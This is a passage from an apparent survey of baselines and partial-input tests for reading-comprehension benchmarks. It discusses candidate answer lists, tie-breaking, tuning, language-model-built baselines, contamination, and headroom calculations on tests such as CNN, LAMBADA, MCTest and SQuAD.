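The difference matters little here because the system with more information still scored lower, with 40.2% on CNN against the Attentive Reader's 63.0%. If it had won, readers could not have told whether the parser or the names explained its higher score.

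### The same allowed answers

The list of allowed answers can affect a baseline's score more than the method does. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents 10,022 passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels, and the system has to supply the last word of each. In one passage, people are dancing in a courtyard and the narrator's feet start tapping. The last sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved ___", and the answer is "dancing".

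Software first removed every passage in which any of four language models, including a 4-gram model, gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Then two people in turn had to guess the word from the whole passage, and up to ten others had to fail to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people passed this second test.

Paperno and colleagues tested an n-gram model that chose from the 60,000 most frequent words in its training text. It got 0.1% right, with or without a cache. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage got 7.3%, because almost half of the answers are names.

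The software filter explains much of the n-gram model's failure. A word with a probability below 1 in 570 is almost never a model's first choice. The n-gram model Paperno and colleagues tested was not one of the four in the filter, but it was trained on similar novels and would fail on many of the same passages. They acknowledge that standard language models are bound to do badly on LAMBADA for this reason. On about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels, the n-gram model scored 19.1%.

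A baseline's score also depends on which answers it can choose from. In *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that the correct word appears earlier in the passage in 83% of cases. When they restricted an n-gram model to the passage's words, excluding stop words, its score rose to 10.7%. They also trained several neural networks to choose a word from the passage, and the Gated-Attention Reader did best.

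| Method | Chooses from | LAMBADA | Unfiltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | 60,000 words | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| n-gram model with cache | 60,000 words | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| Random word | passage, no stop words | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Most frequent word | passage, no stop words | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| n-gram model | passage, no stop words | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| n-gram model with cache | passage, no stop words | 11.8% | 2.2% |
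| Gated-Attention Reader | passage | 49.0% | 9.3% |

The neural network leads by 49 points when the n-gram model chooses from 60,000 words, but by only 37 when both choose from the words in the passage. These figures come from two different n-gram models, which also differ in their training text. Paperno and colleagues used whole novels, while Chu and colleagues used 1.8 million passages whose last word also appeared earlier in the passage. The choice of candidate words probably matters more than the training text, since even a word picked at random from the passage is right 5.6% of the time.

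Limiting the candidate answers to words in the passage helps only because of how LAMBADA was made. In the unfiltered passages, the last word occurs earlier in 14.1% of cases, so no method limited in this way can score higher than that. On those passages, the plain n-gram model scores 19.1%, compared with 9.3% for the neural network.

A baseline may still choose only from the words in the passage on LAMBADA. The official list of allowed answers has 112,745 words, according to the dataset's documentation on DagsHub, and a method that always picks a word from the passage stays within the rules. The floor is therefore at least 11.8%, even for a system that may answer with any word. It also helps to report the highest possible score for each list, which is about 83% for words from the passage and 95% for the 60,000-word list, since the latter lacks 5% of the answers in the development set.

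On CNN, Hermann and colleagues' neural networks had a harder task than the baselines. The counting rules and the word-distance baseline chose only among names, while the networks could answer with any word in their vocabulary and had to learn that the answer is always a name marker. With 380,000 training questions, they probably learned this quickly.

### Ties and other details

Small details in a baseline can matter, such as how it handles ties. Richardson and colleagues originally broke ties at random in their MCTest baseline, but they later corrected this. Scoring on the project's MCTest website now gives partial credit, so if three answers tie for first place and one of them is right, the baseline gets a third of a point. Both rules give the same score on average, but breaking ties at random adds noise.

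With the noise gone, the researchers found that a different balance between the window score and the distance score worked better on the development questions. They had given both a weight of 1 and now chose 11 for MC500 and 10 for MC160. If this weight applies to the distance, as seems likely, then with a weight of 11, being 20 words further away in a 200-word story lowers a candidate's score by 1.1 instead of 0.1, and this penalty now outweighs a rare matching word. They also corrected the mistake in the printed distance formula.

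| Method | MC160, published | MC160, corrected | MC500, published | MC500, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 55.8% | 58.3% | 51.5% | 54.3% |
| Sliding window with distance | 66.25% | 68.02% | 56.67% | 59.93% |
| Textual entailment | 59.8% | 57.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Entailment and window with distance combined | 67.6% | 69.3% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The sliding window on its own has no distance formula and no weight to tune, so only the new treatment of ties should affect its score. Yet its MC500 score rose by almost three points. Either the first set of random picks was unlucky or something else in the program also changed.

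A difference of a few points in a baseline's score can change a conclusion. The MCTest website lists a neural network from 2016 that scored 52.9% on MC500, which is higher than the plain sliding window's published score but lower than its corrected score.

Every program has some rule for ties, even if nobody chose it. Many programs keep the first candidate with the highest score. If the data file always lists the right answer first, such a program resolves every tie involving that answer correctly, which makes the baseline's score too high, and if the right answer is always last, it resolves them all incorrectly.

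Anyone rebuilding the baseline also needs the same stop words, since the distance score ignores them. The MCTest download page provides the original list, which Chu and colleagues reused for LAMBADA. The website also publishes each method's score for every answer, so others can compare methods question by question. This correction itself contained mistakes at first, and in 2014 the researchers replaced a file they had generated using a weight of 10 instead of 11 and a slightly wrong divisor in the distance formula.

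### Similar tuning effort

Researchers usually spend more time on their own system than on the baseline. For the Deep LSTM Reader, Hermann and colleagues considered three layer sizes, three depths, four learning rates, two batch sizes and three levels of dropout (a method that reduces overfitting), for 216 possible combinations. Their word distance baseline had one setting, the maximum penalty per word. It still came within about six points of the Deep LSTM Reader on CNN, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

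Smith and colleagues tested how much they could improve the MCTest baseline. They used windows of every length from 2 to 30 words and added up the scores, whereas the original used one window as long as the question and answer together. They also added the number of matches in the whole story. Long windows can connect words too far apart for the original window, such as the grocery store and the restaurant in the story about James the turtle.

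They then added three components that use linguistic analysis. One replaces pronouns and other references with the name they refer to, and another reverses the word scores for negated questions. The third reduces words to their stems so that "walked" matches "walks". The table shows the accuracy on the training and development questions, with the gain from each component:

| Version | MC160 | MC500 |
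|---|---|---|
| Corrected window with distance | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Many window lengths | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Gain from resolving references | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| Gain from negation rule | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Gain from stemming | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| All together | 75.8% | 65.4% |

On the test questions, the full version scored 72.19% on MC160 and 62.67% on MC500, about four and three points above the corrected baseline. The gain on the MC160 questions used for development was larger, at six points. Some of the rules may therefore fit those questions too closely, although with 240 test questions the difference could also be chance.

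The choice of baseline strongly affects how good other systems look. Narasimhan and Barzilay's 2015 system, which uses relations between sentences, such as cause and effect, scored 63.75% on MC500.

| Baseline for MC500 | Baseline's score | Lead of Narasimhan and Barzilay's system |
|---|---|---|
| Window with distance, as published | 56.67% | 7.1 points |
| Window with distance, corrected | 59.93% | 3.8 points |
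| Smith and colleagues' matcher | 62.67% | 1.1 points |

With 600 test questions, a lead of one point could easily be luck.

It is debatable whether Smith and colleagues' matcher still counts as a simple baseline. Trying more window lengths is still only word matching, but the matcher also relies on a separate language-processing toolkit to work out whom "he" refers to, which is part of understanding a story. A high score from the full matcher is therefore weaker evidence that the questions need no understanding than one from word matching alone. Chen and colleagues' classifier for CNN is a similarly debatable case because it learns how to weigh several surface cues.

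No natural line separates a simple baseline from a system, so it is best to report a score for each stage. Here, the version with many window lengths would be the baseline for pure word matching, and the later stages would show how much each piece of linguistic analysis adds. Smith and colleagues report these scores for the training and development questions but not the test questions.

### Comparable training text

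A model trained on more text, or on text more like the test, has an advantage that has little to do with its method. The language models that Paperno and colleagues tested were all trained on the same 203 million words of novels. It is harder to give people and models the same preparation. The volunteers who took the Children's Book Test, for example, had not read the training books.

Even two models trained on the same text can be hard to compare. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 5-gram models and small GPT-2-style neural networks on up to 3.2 million words of transcribed speech from children's homes. They also trained both kinds of model on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. They wanted to know how much text a neural network needs before it predicts new text better than a 5-gram model.

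Words that do not occur in the training text make it hard to compare the 5-gram model fairly with GPT-2. The 5-gram model replaces all of them with one "unknown word" symbol, while GPT-2 builds each word from smaller pieces. Suppose the name of a family's dog is missing from the training text. If the 5-gram model gives the unknown symbol a probability of 1 in 20, that counts as its probability for the name. If GPT-2 needs three pieces to spell the name and gives each a probability of 1 in 20, its probability for the whole name is 1 in 8,000. The 5-gram model then appears 400 times better at predicting the name, even though it predicts only that some unknown word comes next.

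Unseen words can matter a lot even when they are rare. Feng and Frank found that networks predicted speech from the home they were trained on much better than speech from other homes. Words missing from the training text made up only 6% of the test words but accounted for 95% of this advantage.

To make the comparison fairer, they scored both models only on words that occurred in the 5-gram model's training text. This reduced the 5-gram model's lead, but GPT-2 still overtook it within the same range of training sizes in all four comparisons. The restriction changed that range only when they used the networks from the end of training instead of the versions that did best on separate validation text. In that case, one of the four crossovers came at half the amount of training text.

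Tuning mattered more. Feng and Frank first trained all the networks with the same settings. When they tried seven alternatives, the original settings were never the best.

| Training text and network | GPT-2 overtakes, original settings | GPT-2 overtakes, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Home recordings, smaller network | 800,000 to 1.6 million words | 400,000 to 800,000 |
| Home recordings, larger network | 800,000 to 1.6 million words | 400,000 to 800,000 |
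| Artificial dialogues, smaller network | 400,000 to 800,000 words | 200,000 to 400,000 |
| Artificial dialogues, larger network | 200,000 to 400,000 words | 200,000 to 400,000 |

In this case the neural network, rather than the baseline, had too little tuning, which made the 5-gram baseline look stronger than it was. Even after these corrections, the 5-gram model ignores capital letters and sees only the current utterance, whereas GPT-2 can also use earlier utterances and speaker labels. Feng and Frank therefore don't treat the comparison as a perfectly matched test of the two designs.

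### Baselines built by a language model

Good baselines take time to build, and authors have little incentive to make them strong. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5, build them instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a new deep-learning method. The tasks include predicting how well a compound dissolves and estimating finger forces from nerve signals. None is a reading-comprehension test, but the approach could work for one.

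Claude got the training data and the test inputs without the answers. It had to write one program, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four ordinary processors. It had no internet access and no pretrained models. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times for each task and measured the strength of each baseline as

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score).

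The trivial score comes from a method such as always giving the most common answer. A strength of 0 means the baseline does no better than that trivial method, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published deep-learning method.

The median strength was 0.955 and the mean 0.857. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, mostly because of programming errors. Counting these failed attempts as 0 lowers the mean to 0.796 and leaves the median unchanged.

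The same formula gives the following strengths for some of the classic reading baselines, with random guessing as the trivial method:

| Test | Baseline | Neural network | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Word distance, 50.9% | 63.8% | 0.78 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 5-gram model with cache, 43.9% | 66.6% | 0.60 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 5-gram model, 76.8% | 80.6% | 0.95 |
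| LAMBADA | n-gram model with cache, words from the passage, 11.8% | 49.0% | 0.24 |

A baseline that is badly matched to the task gives very different results. The sliding window, for example, has a strength of −0.06 on CNN. Ellington and colleagues warn that the choice of trivial method also matters. The strength of word distance on CNN falls from 0.78 to 0.58 when the trivial method is the maximum-frequency rule instead of random guessing.

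The automatic baselines are not always simple. The instructions called for "a reasonable baseline model", and only the limits on time, hardware and pretrained models kept it small. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit mainly for neural networks. The results therefore show that small models can often match published ones, but they don't show that the tasks are easy for methods as basic as counting.

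The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores and did not rerun the deep-learning methods under the same limits. The task descriptions gave Claude the published score to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, but did not include the test answers. Claude's training data may also have included some of the articles or datasets.

To find out what the baselines depended on, Ellington and colleagues took away more and more information on nine tasks, four of them from the main set:

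| Information given to Claude | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full article and all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all training data | 0.83 |
| All training data, no article text | 0.82 |
| Abstract and half of the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |
| Names of the data columns only | 0.00 |

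The article text made little difference, but the training data was essential. Without the training data, Claude could rely only on patterns in the test inputs and on what it already knew, such as a physical law. With only nine tasks, the drops when Claude had half or a tenth of the training data could be chance, but the drops in the last three rows are too large for that.

A missing instruction can matter as much as missing data. The normal description of the finger-force task asks for a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and with this description the median strength was 1.01. In the experiment with reduced information, Claude did not get the description, and the strength was only 0.15 even with the full article and all the training data.

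Extra effort helped less. On the same nine tasks, the mean strength was 0.88 when Claude made a single attempt and 0.96 when it could revise its program for five hours, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude could also read the published scores in the five-hour runs but not in the single attempts. The researchers had planned to compare ten tasks but dropped one because the number of times each row was repeated in the test file revealed the answer.

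## Testing whether the question and the passage are both needed

Counting and matching baselines detect only the shortcuts that someone thought to program. A partial-input baseline can detect others, because researchers remove the question or the passage from every item and let a strong model use whatever cues remain. If the model still scores well, it can answer many of the items without the missing part.

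This test complements the matching baselines but cannot replace them, because some shortcuts use a little of both the question and the passage. A program that looks in the passage for a date near words from the question can solve many SQuAD items, but it fails if either text is missing. A low partial-input score therefore does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows with artificial data.

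### How to remove half of an item

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested five benchmarks this way. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on complete items and score it.
2. For the question-only score, replace every passage with text that carries no information, and train the same kind of model again.
3. For the passage-only score, keep each passage with its answer but attach a randomly chosen question, and train again.
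4. Compare both scores with the full score and with chance.

In the toy question "Who gave Ben a kite?", the options are Ann, Ben and Cara. A question-only model can rule out Ben, because people rarely give things to themselves, and then guess between the other two. A passage-only model might learn that names that appear frequently in the passage are often right, and choose Ben.

The passage can be left blank in a multiple-choice test, but a span-extraction system needs a passage to select an answer from. Kaushik and Lipton therefore made fake passages of random words and inserted the candidate answers at random places. For SQuAD, which has no candidate list, they inserted the answers to all the questions about the same paragraph.

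In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) more often damaged the passage than removed it. They replaced certain words with placeholders so that the answer kept its position. Before shuffling a passage, they cut it into pieces as long as the answer, which kept the answer intact.

Results also depend on whether the model is trained on the damaged text. Sugawara and colleagues' BERT model had an F1 of 91.5% on normal SQuAD 1.1 passages. On shuffled passages, it scored 35.9% after training on normal text and 68.0% after training on shuffled text. Much of the drop to 35.9% therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. Retraining gives a better estimate of how much information the damaged text still contains.

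### Results on the classic benchmarks

Kaushik and Lipton used neural networks that were strong at the time: the Gated Attention Reader for most of the cloze tests, QANet for SQuAD, and a memory network for bAbI. bAbI consists of 20 artificial tasks, with short texts and questions that a program generates from templates.

| Test | Full | Question only | Passage only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
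| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 10% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 10% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | about 4% |
| *Who did What* | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | about 32% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% | 4.3% |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93% | 91% | 53% | 50% |

On the Children's Book Test, the sentence with the gap helps more than the story. The question-only network filled in 50.6% of the names correctly, close to the 52% people managed from that sentence alone. The full network, which also reads the story, scored 24 points higher, so the story does matter for names. For verbs and prepositions, Kaushik and Lipton used a weaker memory network, which did slightly better without the story than with it (55.7% against 52.5% for verbs, and 56.9% against 55.2% for prepositions). This fits the high scores of the 5-gram model, which never uses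 the story.

The CNN questions do much better. The full network scores almost 40 points higher than the passage-only one, and Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of their cloze tests. The passage-only score of 38.3% is close to the 39.3% that exclusive frequency reached, so the passage-only network may have learned little more than to choose prominent names. The question-only score of 25.6% is harder to explain, because anonymised names should have kept it near 4%. Perhaps the fake passages or the name markers preserved some trace of the original articles.

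On *Who did What*, the network answered 52.2% of questions correctly from the passage alone, only 15 points below its score with both the question and the passage. The test's makers had already filtered out questions that simple rules could answer. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network learned facts about particular people, since this test keeps real names. If an article mentions a president and his lawyer, for example, the president is the safer guess whatever the question is.

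In bAbI's task 18, which asks about the relative sizes of objects, a network given only the question answered 91% correctly. The template program probably gave the same objects similar sizes in every story, so a network could memorise which was bigger. Other bAbI tasks have the opposite fault of not needing the question. On task 20, the passage-only and full networks both got everything right, and on task 3 the passage-only network beat the full one by 60% to 39%. Extra information cannot make a question harder in principle, so the full network must have trained badly on task 3, and its low score there reflects that training more than the task.

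SQuAD appears to be the soundest of the five, and Kaushik and Lipton praise it as unusually well designed. The passage-only F1 of 14.8% supports them, since it shows that one can rarely guess from the passage alone what a question will ask about. The question-only result is much weaker evidence. Each fake passage held only about five planted answers, so a program that recognised them and picked one at random would be exactly right about a fifth of the time. QANet was exactly right only 0.6% of the time, so it evidently never learned to tell the planted answers from the random words around them. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether the questions can be answered without the passage.

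### Keeping only the last sentence

Answering a question may require only part of the passage. Kaushik and Lipton also trained a memory network on the Children's Book Test with only the last of the 20 context sentences.

| Context | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 sentences | 22.6% | 31.6% | 48.8% | 34.1% |
| Last sentence only | 22.8% | 24.8% | 45.0% | 37.9% |

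Kaushik and Lipton conclude that the last sentence is enough for comparable accuracy. This is doubtful for common nouns, where the score fell by seven points. The objection is more serious for names, because choosing the most frequent name in the passage scores 33.5%, while the network scores only 22.6% with all 20 sentences. The network is hardly using those sentences, so its score does not fall when 19 of them are removed. A test like this is informative only if the full model is good, and Kaushik and Lipton would have learned more by repeating it with the Gated Attention Reader.

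Their broader recommendation holds up better. They argue that anyone who presents a new benchmark or system should report question-only and passage-only scores. Many architectures of the time were supposed to work by matching the question to the passage more closely. Without the partial scores, a reader cannot tell whether a new network does this or is only better at guessing from the passage.

### Scrambling the text

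Damaging the passage in different ways can show what kind of information a system needs from it. The table gives Sugawara and colleagues' results for BERT. The scores in brackets are from BERT after retraining on damaged text.

| Change | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | MCTest (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| No question | 12.0% | 61.6% |
| No passage | – | 32.5% |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9% (68.0%) | 47.2% (55.3%) |
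| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1% (82.4%) | 70.6% (75.0%) |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3% | 82.5% |

MCTest's stories are fictional, so general knowledge is of little help, and BERT scored only a little above chance without the stories. But it scored 61.6% without the question, which suggests that an option that fits the story is often right regardless of the question. The sliding window with distance scores about the same when it is given the question.

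On SQuAD the question is essential, but the order of the sentences hardly matters. BERT kept nine-tenths of its score after retraining on sentences with shuffled words. This fits the finding that the answer is usually a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Scrambling the text exposes this weakness, but removing the whole question or passage does not.

A model can often answer questions about scrambled passages that people cannot understand. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from the exam benchmark RACE that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled all the words in the passages. People could then find grounds for an answer in only 30% of cases, but BERT was still right in 75%. It presumably relied on cues in the answer options or on links between the options and single words in the passage.

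### Questions that general knowledge can answer

A model trained on a lot of text may be able to answer a question from general knowledge, without needing a cue. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained the language model ELECTRA on RACE++, an extended version of RACE, with and without the passages. It scored 85.0% with them and 57.3% without, where chance is 25%. The version trained without passages also scored 54.0% on a different benchmark, CosmosQA, without any training on it. A quirk of one dataset would not transfer so well, so the model must have learned something more general.

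One question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David. To measure how far a model can narrow the options in this way, Liusie and colleagues calculated the effective number of options,

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and p is the probability that the passage-free model gives to each option. If it divides its probability equally among the three girls' names, H is 1.58 and N is 3. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, N is about 1.2. A good question with four options should have an N close to 4 when the passage is missing.

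Three graduate students then answered questions without the passages. They correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions with the lowest N, but only 32% of the 100 with the highest. The measure therefore identifies questions that people can also answer without reading, which makes it useful for writing human exams. It scores each question separately, so a test maker can see which ones to rewrite.

### Testing large language models without the passage

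With current language models, researchers usually skip the retraining and ask the question without its passage. This avoids the problem with fake passages, because the model can write its answer instead of marking it in a passage. But the model may answer correctly because the question's wording contains a cue, because its training text included the benchmark itself, or because the fact appeared elsewhere in that text.

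In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) ran this check on four OLMo models, whose training text is public, to exclude any question that a model could answer without the passage.

| Benchmark | Lowest score without the passage | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| HotpotQA | 2.8% | 9.3% |
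| BoolQ (true or false) | 36.4% | 61.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52.1% | 56.5% |

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 can explain why the models scored so much higher on it than on SQuAD 1.1, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had memorised half of one benchmark and almost none of the other. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, count 5,945 unanswerable questions among the 11,873 in SQuAD 2.0's development set. Wu and colleagues' instructions told the models to return "unanswerable" if they thought a question had no answer. That is a reasonable response when the passage is missing, and it matches the answer key on half the questions. A model that gave this response to all the unanswerable questions and answered 5% of the others correctly would score about 52.5%, close to what the OLMo models got. Similarly, when Sugawara and colleagues deleted the questions, BERT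 declined to answer every item and scored 50.1%.

The unanswerable questions may not explain the whole score. Crowd workers often wrote them by swapping a name or adding a word such as "never", so some may be recognizable from their wording. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would largely settle how much each kind contributes.

Because the models could decline to answer, the SQuAD 1.1 rates also underestimate what they know. On BoolQ, two of the four models scored clearly below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because they often declined. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark about documents that change over time, reports that Claude frequently refused to answer without the document, saying it lacked the information. That is sensible for an assistant, but it hides any partial knowledge. Researchers who want to measure what a model can guess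 should tell it to answer every question.

Estimates for the same benchmark can therefore differ widely. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that small ordinary models answered 11% to 40% of SQuAD questions without the passage, far more than the OLMo models did. The two tests probably differ in their questions, instructions or scoring, so the rates are not comparable. Within that study, however, versions of the same models trained on anonymised text answered less than 2%, which suggests that nearly all of the ordinary models' success came from knowledge about names rather than cues in the questions.

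Memory can help even when the passage is present. Wu and colleagues gave the models later, edited versions of the Wikipedia passages and kept only questions that a model could not answer without a passage. Accuracy tended to fall as the edited text became less similar to the version in the training data. One OLMo model's accuracy fell from 71% on the most similar BoolQ passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edits had probably not made the questions unanswerable.

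### Fresh news and private-looking documents

A test made from today's news cannot be in an existing model's training text. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a program that collects the day's articles and has a language model write four-option questions about them. Making 2,350 questions on 22 March 2025 cost about four dollars. They tested models on the questions with and without the source article.

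| Model | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6% | 55.1% |

The article makes a large difference, but GPT-4o's 60% without it is far above the 25% expected from guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it had no idea, it must have known or worked out the answer to a fraction k of the questions, where

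k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.60,

so k is about 0.47. Exposure to the test cannot explain this. Li and colleagues point out that many news stories run for months, so a model can draw on older reports. Some questions were not about news at all, such as the year in which Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. In a check of question quality, human reviewers marked about a quarter of the items they judged as not fresh.

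The options may help too. The instructions called for at least one wrong option that closely resembles the right one, so a model could favour options that look like one another. Li and colleagues did not test the options alone, so their results do not show how much this matters.

Li and colleagues asked four people to answer 100 questions before reading the articles. The people got 10 right, which the researchers take as confirmation that prior knowledge is not enough to answer the questions. But 10% is well below chance because the form let people choose "I do not know", so the result cannot be compared with the scores of models that had to pick an option.

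*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows how to separate guessing from knowledge. Its benchmark contains questions about 800 PDF documents, mostly reports, forms and filings. Six models had to answer 500 questions without seeing any document, under instructions not to refuse. They got between 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 15.2% (GPT-5) right. The researchers estimated that lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers account for about 3 points. They attribute the remaining 8 points, on average, to facts from the training data. For instance, GPT-5 correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened.

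The word "contamination" covers two different things. A model may have read the benchmark's answer key, which gives it an unfair advantage, or it may know a fact, such as when a restaurant opened, only because it has read widely. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that the usual contamination checks, which look for the benchmark's text in the training data, cannot detect the second kind. Testing a model without the passage detects both kinds but does not distinguish them. Either one is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure reading, because the model can answer without reading the passage.

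### Removing the question from newer tests

A capable model can also reconstruct missing input. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options of exam questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the science questions in the ARC benchmark. The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on trivial cues. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini no longer answered correctly.

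More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to infer the question. On ARC, when a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the correct option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, though it passed the checks that Balepur and colleagues applied. Inferring a hidden question takes skill, so a high options-only score does not always mean that a model relied on shallow cues.

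Partial-input tests are now used well beyond reading comprehension. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's work and must identify the step that caused the failure. On 311 logs from one agent, a simple word-based classifier found the faulty step every time, even though it scored each step on its own and the task should require comparing steps. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8% of cases. An even simpler rule, choosing the last step that contains any written reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors, and the agent's logs contained no reasoning after that step.

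To check whether models used this second cue, Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. Small models they had trained on the benchmark's answers lost between 31 and 99 points. Of the two models with no such training, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

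## What a high or low baseline score shows

To put results from different benchmarks on a common scale, one can calculate the share of the headroom that a system covers:

share covered = (system's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The share is 0% for a system that only equals the floor and 100% for one that reaches the ceiling.

### How the floor changes the verdict

Hermann and colleagues' best network on CNN, the Impatient Reader, scored 63.8%. With Chen and colleagues' estimate of 75% as the ceiling, it covers

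(63.8 − 4) / (75 − 4) = 59.8 / 71 = 84%

of the range above chance, but only

(63.8 − 50.9) / (75 − 50.9) = 12.9 / 24.1 = 54%

of the range above word distance. At 84% the task looks nearly solved, and at 54% it looks about half solved. The table adds two more starting points and a later network by Chen and colleagues that scored 72.7%.

| Starting point | Its score | Impatient Reader, 63.8% | Later network, 72.7% |
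|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 84% | 97% |
| Exclusive frequency | 39.3% | 69% | 94% |
| Word distance | 50.9% | 54% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 67.9% | −58% | 68% |

The later network leads in every row, but its lead grows from 13 points when scores are measured from chance to 36 when they are measured from the word-distance baseline. Chance is a poor starting point for a claim about reading, because word distance alone covers 66% of the range above chance.

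The result also depends on the ceiling, which is only a rough estimate. If the true ceiling were 83%, the Impatient Reader would cover 40% of the range above word distance instead of 54%. Dividing by the headroom also magnifies sampling error. On 3,198 test questions, a score near 64% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, which becomes seven points with a headroom of 24.

The formula fails if the assumed ceiling is below the floor. On the prepositions of the Children's Book Test, the 5-gram baseline scores 76.8%, people score 70.8% and Hill and colleagues' memory network scores 70.3%. With the human score as the ceiling, the network would cover (70.3 − 76.8) / (70.8 − 76.8) = 108% of the headroom, although it scores lower than both people and the baseline.

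A system can also outscore a simple baseline while missing many questions that the baseline gets right. As Xu and Gao point out, the difference between their accuracies equals gains (questions only the system gets right) minus losses (questions only the baseline gets right). The Impatient Reader's lead of 13 points over word distance could mean 13 points of gains and no losses, or 30 points of gains and 17 of losses. In the second case, the Impatient Reader would miss a third of the questions that word distance gets right.

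### A classifier built from simple cues

Chen and colleagues suspected that Hermann and colleagues' baselines for CNN, especially the parser-based system, were too weak to show what ordinary language-processing methods could do. They therefore built a classifier that describes each name in an article by eight kinds of features:

1. whether the name occurs in the article;
2. whether it occurs in the question;
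3. how often it occurs in the article;
4. where it first occurs;
5. whether the one or two words on either side of the gap also appear next to the name;
6. how far the question's words are from the name, on average;
7. whether the name shares a sentence with another name or a verb from the question;
8. whether a parser finds the same grammatical link from some word to the gap and to the name.

A ranking program learned from the training questions how to combine these features. The resulting classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN test set, higher than any individual neural network published at the time. The closest was Hill and colleagues' memory network, with 66.8%. But a combination of several memory networks scored 69.4%, and on the Daily Mail questions the Attentive Reader scored 69.0% to the classifier's 68.3%.

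Chen and colleagues removed one kind of feature at a time and found that the match between neighbouring words mattered most. Removing it lowered the score on the validation questions by 6.6 points, compared with 3.4 for frequency and at most 1.7 for any other feature.

The eight losses add up to less than 16 points, although the full classifier is about 63 points above chance. The features evidently overlap. A name with the right neighbouring words is usually also close to the question's other words and often frequent, so the classifier can still find the answer when one cue is removed.

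Chen and colleagues also built the network that scored 72.7%, a modified Attentive Reader. The original scored 63.0%. They changed how the network compares the question with the article, removed a layer and let it choose only among names in the article, but they think only the new comparison mattered much. With word distance as the floor, the changes raised the share of headroom covered from 50% to 90%. Much of the headroom that the original network left was therefore due to its design, not to questions that demanded deeper reading.

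### One hundred questions read by hand

Chen and colleagues then drew 100 CNN validation questions at random and sorted them by what a reader would need to answer them.

| Type of question | Number | Classifier right | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
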